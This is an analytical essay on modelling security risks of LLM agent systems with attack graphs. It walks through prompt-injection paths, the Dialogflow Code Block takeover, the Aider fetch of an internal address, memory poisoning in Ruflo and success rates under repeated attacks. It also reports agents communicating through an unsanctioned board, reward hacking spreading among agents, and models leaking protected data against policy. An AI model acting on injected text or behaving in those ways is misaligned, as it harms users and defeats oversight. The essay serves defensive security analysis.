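Agent risk = number of links to other agents × attack success rate

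The number of links an agent has stands in for impact, on the theory that a well-connected agent can spread an attack further, but it is a poor substitute. In the email application's description, the categoriser has four links and the drafter has three, or two each if only links on the path to the stolen data are counted. Both agents run on the same model, so the drafter would score no higher than the categoriser, even though the drafter can send the owner's mail to strangers and the categoriser sorts messages into folders.

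ATAG calculates the risk of each step in a path by multiplying the success rate of the attack used, the risk of any earlier steps the step needs and a score that the analyst gives to the rule. If the three attacks on the trip planner each worked 60% of the time and every rule had a score of 1, the path's risk would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The formula has no separate term for harm, so a path that ends in a misleading restaurant tip and one that ends in a stolen mailbox can get the same score.

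Multiplying also gives too low a probability when several rules depend on the same earlier step, because that step is counted more than once. The path to data theft in the email application has six steps. If each worked half the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all six would be 0.5^6, or about 0.016. ATAG's formula gives 0.5^10, or about 0.001, because it counts the injection into the orchestrator four times and the collection of the malicious email twice. A Bayesian attack graph would avoid this by giving each step a single node.

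Gandhi and colleagues report no scores for either application, so the ranking remains a proposal, with no example to compare with an expert's judgment.

### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) works from the design of a healthcare assistant instead of a finished application. The assistant uses health records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. An orchestrator plans the tasks, calls outside tools such as translators and passes the results to the model.

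They drew attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with safeguards attached to the steps they hinder. Each tree starts from an attacker's goal: to interfere with treatment, leak health records or block access to them. On a typical path, the attacker needs only one of a set of preconditions to gain a foothold, then carries out the attack.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give every step an exploitability value, using the formula from CVSS version 3.1 base scores. They take the highest value when the attacker has alternatives, since he will choose the easiest, and the lowest when he needs several steps, since the hardest one limits him. They add impact only once, at the goal. A stolen session might help an attacker leak records or alter treatment, and rating that harm at every step would count it repeatedly. This is sensible and close to FIRST's advice on scoring chains.

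In the prompt injection path, for example, the attacker must control what reaches the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to do this.

| Foothold | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Taking over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Taking over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepting the connection | 2.22 |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 |

The injection gets an exploitability score of 3.89, the maximum in CVSS version 3.1, so the path does too. Interfering with treatment counts only as a High loss of integrity, so the path scores 7.5, the same as the flaw that exposed everything on a server.

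The same method gives these scores for all 15 paths.

| Attacker's goal | Paths | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with treatment | 5 | Four at 7.5, one at 5.9 |
| Leak health records | 3 | All at 7.5 |
| Block access to records | 7 | Six at 7.5, one at 6.5 |

### Whether CVSS works better on paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi offer their method as a reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS scores for individual attacks on language models varied too little to be useful. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that CVSS scores can distinguish attacks once analysts score whole paths through a system.

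But 13 of their 15 paths have the same score, whereas the scores of Mansour Bahar and Wazan's 56 attacks ranged from Medium to Critical. The number of steps in a path also doesn't affect its score. A path with ten steps, each as easy as possible, would score the same as a path with one such step, even though the attacker could fail at any of the ten.

The source of the exploitability values makes this worse. Nobody had deployed the assistant, so Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for published CVE records that resembled each step and copied their values. When several records fitted, they used the most exploitable one. They then took the easiest of the alternative footholds. Both choices push scores towards the maximum. If each of five footholds independently had a 30% chance of getting the top value, there would be an 83% chance that at least one got it.

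Borrowed values are reasonable for a first look at a design, when the alternative is guessing. But a CVE record describes how attackers reach a flaw in another product, and the analyst decides which product is similar enough. The borrowed values therefore can't show that CVSS distinguishes between attacks on this assistant.

Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their focus on attackers who come over a network, and to giving each goal a single High impact. They argue that the trees still show where defenders could break each path, and that the change in a score after adding a defence matters more than the score itself. This is a good argument for drawing the trees, but in making it they concede that the scores barely distinguish the paths.

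### Choke points and sets of defences

The trees do show weaknesses that several attacks share. Weak authentication, meaning poor checks on who is logging in or calling an interface, is a precondition in 10 of the 15 paths. Some of this overlap arises because Nagaraja and Bahsi use one borrowed CVE record to represent weak checks in different parts of the system.

Authentication is also less of a choke point than it looks, because it is always one of several possible footholds. An attacker may be able to use another, as he could use the laptop to get around the repaired gateway. All seven paths that block access to records can also start from an interface that accepts unlimited requests, which is just as easy to exploit, so fixing authentication alone would leave all seven scores unchanged.

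To compare defences, Nagaraja and Bahsi change the CVSS values of the steps that each defence protects, then recalculate the path. They also rate each defence's cost from 1 to 4, based on the engineering, equipment and staff time it requires and the disruption it causes. They do this in detail for prompt injection and for orchestration errors, in which an attacker tampers with the tasks or data that the orchestrator handles.

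| Steps protected | Prompt injection: score | Cost levels | Orchestration errors: score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Main footholds only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All footholds | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| The attack itself | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| All footholds and the attack | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

This is the most useful part of the framework because it shows engineers that protecting one foothold achieves little while others stay open. It also shows that a team unable to change the log-in system can still lower the score by separating instructions from data in the model's input.

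For prompt injection, however, the most thorough option, which includes human approval of important clinical actions, scores no better than protecting the footholds alone. The score depends on the harder part of the path, and gaining the footholds is already as hard as the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that approval still makes the system safer, which is surely right, but their formula doesn't reflect this.

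The tree also requires the attacker to have a foothold for indirect injection, but someone who plants an instruction in an outside medical database doesn't need to take over anyone's computer or account. If that attack had its own path, stronger log-ins wouldn't affect it, and its score would stay at 7.5 by Nagaraja and Bahsi's values. The score of 5.3 for protecting all the footholds is therefore too low. ATAG's email graph has much the same fault, since both methods put the attacker on the user's side of the application, when the attacker's text may come in through the data.

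### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Sometimes the model's behaviour hardly matters, and an ordinary permissions graph explains the damage. Companies use Dialogflow CX, a Google cloud service, to build customer-service chatbots, and developers can add their own Python code to a chatbot in sections called Code Blocks. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how someone who could edit one chatbot could take control of others.

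1. The attacker has permission to edit one chatbot. An edit can include a Code Block, so he can run any Python code he likes.
2. His code runs in an environment that Google shares among all the chatbots with Code Blocks in the same project, the container for a customer's cloud resources.
3. In that environment, he can overwrite the file that controls how Code Blocks run.
4. His version of the file then runs whenever a customer writes to any of these chatbots. It can copy the conversation to an outside server and make the chatbot ask for a password.

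Afterwards he could restore the original Code Block, and the company's logs wouldn't show that he had replaced the file.

The path consists of a permission, a shared environment and a file that the attacker's code should not have been able to change, and it involves no prompt injection or jailbreak. It closely resembles the attack that MulVAL traced from a file server to the workstations that ran the server's programs. The graph shows that permission to edit one chatbot, perhaps one that answers questions about opening hours, also leads to the chatbot that handles insurance claims. An analyst who looked only at the first chatbot might see little at stake.

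The attack required an edit permission, which limits the realistic attackers to malicious insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it knew of no customers whose systems had been compromised.

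A company using Dialogflow would have struggled to draw this graph in advance, because Google managed the shared environment and customers couldn't inspect it. ATAG wouldn't have helped much, because its links connect agents that exchange data, and these chatbots didn't need to exchange any.

Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in Vertex AI, another Google platform for building agents. Taking over one service agent gave them access to data in the customer's project and to restricted source code in a Google project, because the default permissions were broad. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how the platform uses accounts and agents.

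### Drawing the graph from code

An analyst who describes an application by hand can easily leave out a link. Several projects in 2026 extracted the links from the application itself. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reads an agent program's source code and draws a graph of its agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. The software reports a risk when text from a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a powerful tool.

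They ran it on 5,399 public programs and found such risks in 238, or 4.4%. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73 as real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the software had overrated the danger of the tool at the end of it. Some of these tools could only read a database, for instance, and others only did arithmetic. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that the software had missed nine.

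Safeguards can also make a path harmless. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents a similar tool that also looks for safeguards along the path, such as a list of permitted commands. In 67 collections of agent code, the tool found 23,866 places where a program could do something sensitive, such as run a command or change a file. Cui investigated 22 cases by reproducing the behaviour. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting a decision, and safeguards prevented the other 20 from qualifying. Twenty-two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a list of dangerous operations is a poor basis for setting priorities.

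Cui's tool doesn't identify which accounts an installed agent runs under or what those accounts are allowed to do. Source code often doesn't contain these details, and in the Dialogflow case they determined how far the damage could spread.

A graph built while an agent runs can record some of the agent's behaviour. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an access-control system that adds a node for each tool call and a link for each message between agents. If a user asks one agent to read a text message and that agent then contacts the agent that controls the phone's settings, the new link appears in the graph. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph that combines an application's models, tools and long-term memory with a record of its agents' goals, reasoning and actions. Investigators can use it to trace an attack back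 through an agent's memory to an earlier session. These records cover only what agents have done, so an owner can't use them alone to find a path that nobody has taken yet.

### Testing the paths by attacking

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to decide which attacks to try, then carries them out. Its software analyses an agent's code, marks known and suspected weaknesses and safeguards on the graph, and looks for paths from outside input to sensitive operations. A language model then writes an attack for each path and spreads it over up to five messages so it looks like part of a normal task.

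One path went through Aider, a coding agent. The attacker's instructions for a software project gave an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm the fetch, but neither the function that extracted the address nor the one that opened it checked where it led. Aider therefore sent a request to an internal service that outsiders should not be able to reach. The graph connected the two missing checks, which a scanner might have listed separately.

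Across five coding agents, the software derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE identifiers. In a separate test on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, it found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities, while the same language model without the graph found at most two. These results are much better evidence than ATAG's case studies, because the researchers didn't write a rule for each attack beforehand. The paths that failed aren't necessarily safe, since a longer conversation or a better-written attack might have worked.

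For analysts who don't have time to test everything, Lv and colleagues provide a priority score:

Priority = 0.7 × total severity of the weaknesses on the path − 0.3 × length of the path

A path's total severity and its length are each divided by the largest value among the paths. Longer paths lose points because they are harder to complete, but paths with more weaknesses gain points, even if the attacker has to exploit every one of them. Suppose one path has a single weakness with a severity of 8 and passes through four components, while another has three such weaknesses and passes through six components. The shorter path scores 0.7 × 8/24 − 0.3 × 4/6, or 0.03, and the longer one scores 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. If the attacker needed all three weaknesses, an analyst who tested the highest-scoring path first would start with the harder attack.

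Lv and colleagues tested all 70 paths, so the order made no difference to their results. They could use those results to check the score by counting how many of the 44 vulnerabilities an analyst would have found if they had tested only the 20 highest-priority paths.

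## Where AI components break the assumptions of attack graphs

Attack graphs rely on stable probabilities, known connections and repairs that remove a flaw. Language models weaken all of these assumptions, some much more than others. For example, a model can ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. Lv and colleagues attacked coding agents along 70 paths and counted each path as confirmed or not, but a path that failed might have worked on another attempt.

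### Success rates when attackers try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who sends the email assistant ten newsletters, each with a 20% chance of success, has an 89% chance that at least one works. An analyst who wrote 0.2 on the link from the newsletter to the model would badly underestimate a patient attacker's chances. This error is easy to correct, and attackers can retry attacks on ordinary servers too.

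A harder problem is that the 20% is an average. If every customer's assistant obeys one newsletter in five, the 89% figure for ten newsletters is right. But if a fifth of the assistants always obey, because of how their owners have set them up, and the others never do, ten newsletters would work no better than one, and the attacker's chance against a given customer would stay at 20%.

Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers newer models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

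| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Opus 5, coding tasks | 2.7% | 67.5% after 200 | Over 99% |

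The rate for Opus 4.6 is close to the hypothetical model's 20%. By the formula, attackers would have had an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, but they had reached only 78.6% after 200. This is probably because attacks nearly always fail on some tasks and often succeed on others. When Opus 5 operated a computer, for instance, five of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in the same one of 14 test scenarios. A graph should therefore use a rate measured over as many attempts as the attacker can make.

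Even that rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, trained it against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
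|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Opus 5 also went from looking more robust than Fable 5.1 to looking less robust. The probes in the last column inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the rate for Opus 5 by four fifths, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

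Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private coding agent but less convincing for a public product such as the email assistant. An attacker could open an account, practise on his own mailbox until he found a newsletter that worked nearly every time, and send his victims only that one.

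Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied attackers who practise in this way. One language model wrote an injection, another graded how far the target had followed it, and the first then rewrote the injection. The researchers tested 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, such as sending an unauthorised email, and checked whether the action had actually happened.

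About 5% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded, and the success rate within four attempts was 30%. Four attempts at 5% each can give at most 20%, so the two figures probably don't count attempts in the same way. Hofer and colleagues also found that stronger models wrote more effective injections, though models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. A success rate can go out of date when attackers get better models, even if the target stays the same.

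Targets are also improving. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Gray Swan's attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic later reported rates of 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise for Opus 5. An analyst who had used the 2.0% figure in an attack graph would have had to more than double it because the test changed.

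### One text against several agents

Suppose a company handles its mail with three agents, all built on the hypothetical model. One reads incoming messages, one sorts them and one replies. An attack works only if all three obey the attacker's text. If their failures are independent, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the agents share a model, so a text that works on one may well work on the others. If it always does, the probability is 20%, 25 times higher. ATAG's path score multiplies success rates, so it equals the lower figure.

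A Bayesian graph can represent the shared weakness if the analyst knows how likely each agent is to obey a text that the previous agent obeyed. If that probability is q, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × q × q, which is 12.8% when q is 0.8. The benchmarks measure how often attacks work on one agent, and nobody seems to have published good estimates of q.

Some evidence suggests that q is high when agents share a model. Hofer and colleagues developed single injections meant to work across many tasks, and these also succeeded on tasks and in settings they weren't written for. This is partly because an agent's input already describes its tools and surroundings, so the attacker's text can leave out these details and be general enough to work in several places.

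Using different models may make their failures more independent. Injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models failed against GPT-5. Related models are less likely to fail independently, though. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 when it had no extra safeguards. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its benchmark because they transferred well between models, so attackers who look for such attacks can evidently find them.

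The attacker's text also has to reach the next agent. If the sorting agent passes on only a label such as "urgent", the replying agent never receives the instruction. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how often injections worked at different points in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Injected instructions got an agent to act outside its role in 43% of attempts when they were in tool results and in 31% when they were in messages from other agents. Each figure is the highest rate among three of the 2024 models tested, so current rates are probably lower. The paper measured each kind of attack separately, so it doesn't show how often one text would take over several agents in a row.

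Shared models matter across customers too. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant independently obeys with probability 0.2, the attacker will take over about 200 mailboxes, and nearly always between 160 and 240. If the text works on either all of the assistants or none, the average is still 200, but there is a one-in-five chance of losing all thousand mailboxes at once. A graph of a single customer's mailbox looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show the supplier which of these risks it faces.

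Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how well safeguards work. Anthropic combines its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both only if their misses were independent. But an instruction that looks like a normal business request could be hard for either layer to recognise, so they would tend to miss the same attacks. In the browser tests, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with both layers on.

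### Links that nobody drew

An administrator can check a firewall's settings to see which machines may contact which others, but the owner of an agent has no similar list of the places its text can come from. An agent chooses its tools while it works, and anything it reads may contain an instruction. For the email assistant, an analyst would draw a link from incoming messages to the model, but might forget calendar invitation titles, attachment names and the descriptions of the model's tools. Paul and Nandy attacked through tool descriptions and succeeded in 42% of attempts.

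Agents that exchange messages add more links. Six agents that can all write to one another have 30 one-way connections, not counting their tools. In an example from Paul and Nandy, a compliance agent reads a tool result that contains an instruction to approve every request. It sends its approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the approval and passes it on. A filter at the edge of the system can't catch the message between the two agents because that message never crosses the edge.

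One defense is to list which agents should write to which others and flag any other messages. A detector built this way caught 84% of attempts to mislead the orchestrator. This approach suits a system with one fixed job but would be harder to use in an assistant whose tasks change every day. Signing the messages cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This drop is surprisingly large, because a signature shows which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent could presumably still sign its own.

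Sometimes a product is meant to let a stranger's text determine an action. Wang and colleagues describe tasks in which a user authorises an agent to act on what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file or choosing between actions based on a condition. An owner might tell the email assistant to accept whichever appointment the plumber offers. The assistant then has to act on the plumber's email, so an analyst can't simply delete that link as a flaw. Wang and colleagues found that existing tests largely leave out such tasks, which makes defences that work by ignoring outside text look better than they are.

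Agents can also find connections that nobody intended. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Ordinary networks contain unknown links too, such as when an engineer connects an isolated test machine to the network for an afternoon. An analyst doesn't need to predict which tool an agent will choose, because the software around the model has a finite list of tools the model may call, and the graph can include all of them.

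### Components that depend on their neighbours

In a simple attack graph, each component's chance of failing is independent of the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) gives reason to doubt this for agents in a team. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents could get credit for a task by cheating. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

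These results concern cheating on a task rather than obeying an attacker, so they don't show that injections spread in this way. But they do show that a rate measured on one agent alone can be far too low for the same agent in a team. Suppose the coding agent's work goes to a reviewing agent that approves harmful code 2% of the time when tested alone. An analyst would multiply that by the coding agent's 20% chance of being hijacked and get 0.4%. If the reviewer's rate rose to 44% whenever the coding agent had been hijacked, the right answer would be 8.8%.

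Bayesian graphs can express one agent's influence on another, because each node's probability can depend on the nodes before it. But an agent with five neighbours, each either hijacked or not, could need 32 separate probabilities, which someone would have to measure. Agents that influence one another also create loops, which complicate the calculation.

The model that answers a request may not be the one named in the attack graph. When a filter detects that a request touches on cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 hands it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack involved requests it answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. A graph with a node for Fable 5.1 would therefore describe a model that didn't answer most of the requests. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus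 4.8, because the filter determined which requests it received and may have sent it the more dangerous ones.

### Repairs that leave the flaw in place

Once the hospital updates its picture library, an analyst can delete the bug from the graph, but retraining a language model only changes how often it follows an attacker's instructions. If the supplier of the hypothetical model halved that rate from 20% to 10%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 89%. To bring that chance below 5%, the supplier would have to reduce the rate to about 0.5%. Methods that look for the cheapest set of repairs to close every path don't work here, because no amount of retraining is known to close this path.

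Retraining may help against some attacks and not others. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. But the earlier version of Shade succeeded almost as often against Fable 5.1 (9.3% of attempts) as against Fable 5 (9.7%).

A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. In the browser tests without extra safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 2.6% against Fable 5.1, so a company that moved from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 for its abilities would have increased its exposure. When a supplier replaces the model behind a service without notice, the product's owner may not know that the earlier test results no longer apply.

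An attack can persist in an agent's memory after the vulnerability is fixed. Ruflo is open-source software that coordinates coding agents. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, the default installation before version 3.16.3 let anyone who could reach it over a network run commands without logging in. The attacker could read the keys to the owner's AI provider accounts and plant entries in the memory where agents store what they have learned.

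The cause was a missing log-in check, which an ordinary attack graph represents well, and the new version closed the path. But Callahan (2026) points out in *RufRoot* that installing the new version doesn't remove entries planted earlier. A graph drawn after the update would show no route from the internet to the agents, even though the store might still contain an attacker's instructions that an agent could read.

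In conventional systems too, an attacker who has stolen a password or installed a hidden program can keep using it after the flaw is patched, but investigators know to look for both. A planted memory is probably harder to find, because it may be one ordinary sentence among thousands, such as advice to send a copy of test results to a certain address. The owner can wipe the store or restore an old copy, but would lose genuine lessons.

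Memory also affects the accuracy of monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability. Without memory, a hijack usually ends when the conversation does, so the assumption overstates the attacker's power. The assumption is quite accurate if the attacker can store instructions that the agent will read in later sessions.

### Assuming that any model can be taken over

The best reply to all of this is that networks have always included people, who are also unpredictable. Nobody knows the exact probability that a given employee will open a malicious attachment, and it changes with the employee's mood and the attacker's skill. Security teams assume that somebody will open it, so they can decide what an employee's computer should be able to reach without knowing the probability. Sommestad and Sandström made the same assumption when they wrote scripts to imitate employees who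 clicked on everything.

Analysts can treat language models in the same way. Instead of estimating whether a model will obey, they can assume the worst and trace what follows, using rules much like MulVAL's:

1. If an outsider can write text that a model reads, he may control that model.
2. If he controls a model, he can use every tool that the software lets it call, with any input the tool accepts.
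3. If one of those tools produces text that another model reads, he may control that model as well.

A limit counts only if ordinary code enforces it. A mail server that rejects unknown addresses counts because it works whatever the model has read, but a system prompt telling the email assistant never to write to strangers doesn't, because a hijacked model can ignore it.

| Product | Text from outsiders | What the software permits | Worst outcome |
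|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Articles that users paste in | Showing text to the user | A misleading answer |
| Email assistant | Every incoming email | Reading the mailbox and sending mail to any address | A stranger gets the contents of the mailbox |
| Coding agent | Bug reports | Changing the company's code and releasing it | Every customer runs harmful code |

The table doesn't include success rates, so it would be the same whether a model obeyed 1% or 90% of the time. Retries, shared models and unannounced updates don't change it either. It includes every tool the agent may use, so it covers whichever ones the agent chooses.

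The table also shows where a repair would close a path. The email assistant's maker could have the mail server send only to addresses the owner has approved. An attacker who controlled the model could still distort a summary or write something embarrassing to the owner's friends, but he couldn't send the mailbox to himself.

The company with the coding agent could split it into two agents. One would read bug reports, hold no credentials and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the affected part of the program and the urgency. The other would hold the credentials and see only the form, which has no place for text written by an attacker. However, the agent that writes the repair would have to work without the reporter's own description of the bug.

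Paul and Nandy tested such limits by giving each of their six agents access to only the tools its role required, and enforcing this outside the models. In their tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It did much less to stop the injections themselves. The success rate for injected instructions fell from 43% to 34% in tool results and stayed at 31% in messages between agents. This is about what one should expect, because the safeguard is meant to limit what a fooled model can do, not to keep it from being fooled.

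Published design rules for agents turn the same idea into a checklist. In 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can steal data from such an agent by asking it to. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published later that year, covers other kinds of harm as well. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

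- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The chatbot has only the first property, while the email assistant and the coding agent have all three. To summarise the morning's mail, the assistant has to read both strangers' messages and private ones, so its maker would have to restrict sending, either by limiting it to the list of approved addresses or by asking the owner to confirm each message. The coding agent could keep all three properties if an engineer approved every release.

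The rule is easier to apply than a graph but cruder. An agent that has no private data but reads strangers' text and can send email satisfies the rule, yet an attacker could still use it to send fraudulent messages in its owner's name. A checklist for a single agent can also miss harm that arises from several agents together. Paul and Nandy similarly argue that published design patterns for protecting individual agents don't cover the case where one agent trusts another's output. If an agent that reads the web writes notes for an agent that holds credentials, each may satisfy the rule while the pair doesn't. A graph that follows text from one model to the next would show this.

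### Where the worst-case graph falls short

Assuming that every model can be taken over exaggerates the danger, sometimes greatly. With all its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood ten attempts in each of the 110 browser scenarios. The graph treats it the same as Opus 5 without safeguards, which the stronger version of Shade hijacked in 91% of attempts. A company that followed the graph strictly might give up a useful product over an attack that rarely works. If most of its agents read outside text, the graph may mark nearly everything as exposed, much as MulVAL did after Sommestad and Sandström corrected its inputs.

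The graph also can't help a company choose between models. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1. They succeeded in 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most of the others. These differences are large enough to matter to the maker of an email assistant, which has to read strangers' mail. But the reversal between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is a reason not to choose a model based on any single test. Also, although Gray Swan ran the tests, the results appear in Anthropic's own report.

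Restricting permissions can make agents less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Defences that controlled an agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some tripled the computing required and others refused so often that the agent was useless for complex tasks. An owner who wants an assistant to book whatever time a plumber suggests has to accept some of the risk that restricting its permissions would remove.

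An attack graph built on permissions also depends on ordinary code enforcing them. A graph of Ruflo that assumed every caller had logged in would have been wrong, and so would a graph of Google's Dialogflow that treated the chatbots in a project as separate. The agents that METR investigated were also supposed to be isolated. Engineers can find and repair these conventional mistakes, but the graph is only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of which limits the code actually enforces.

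Harm that stays within an agent's permissions is harder to deal with. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prepare a product offer for a customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation they could see. In a document such as a launch checklist, an outsider claimed that the offer had to include these details. The models were allowed to see the details and to make the tool call, and the trusted policy restricted only whether they could put the details into the call.

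Five versions of DeepSeek and Claude models each copied protected details into the call in between 20.8% and 75.0% of sessions. In the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction, the models broke it 40 times. The share of sessions with a leak fell from 66.7% under the weakest wording of the privacy policy to 26.7% under the strongest. Each model had only 24 sessions, and the researchers recorded the calls without sending them, so the figures show that models leak protected details, but not how often they do so in real products.

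The email assistant could fail in the same way. Its owner asks it to get a quote from an insurer, and a comparison website says that every request must include the applicant's medical history, which is in the mailbox. The assistant is allowed to read the mailbox, and the owner has approved the insurer's address for outgoing email. A permission graph would show both links working as intended, and the list of approved addresses wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the medical history.

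The graph would have to record which data may go to which recipient, and for what purpose, to catch this. Dong and colleagues built a checker that compares each field of a tool call against a policy of this kind before the call runs. Someone has to write that policy, which is manageable for a form with four protected fields. An assistant that writes ordinary letters is a much harder case, because the checker would have to detect a medical history that the model had paraphrased.
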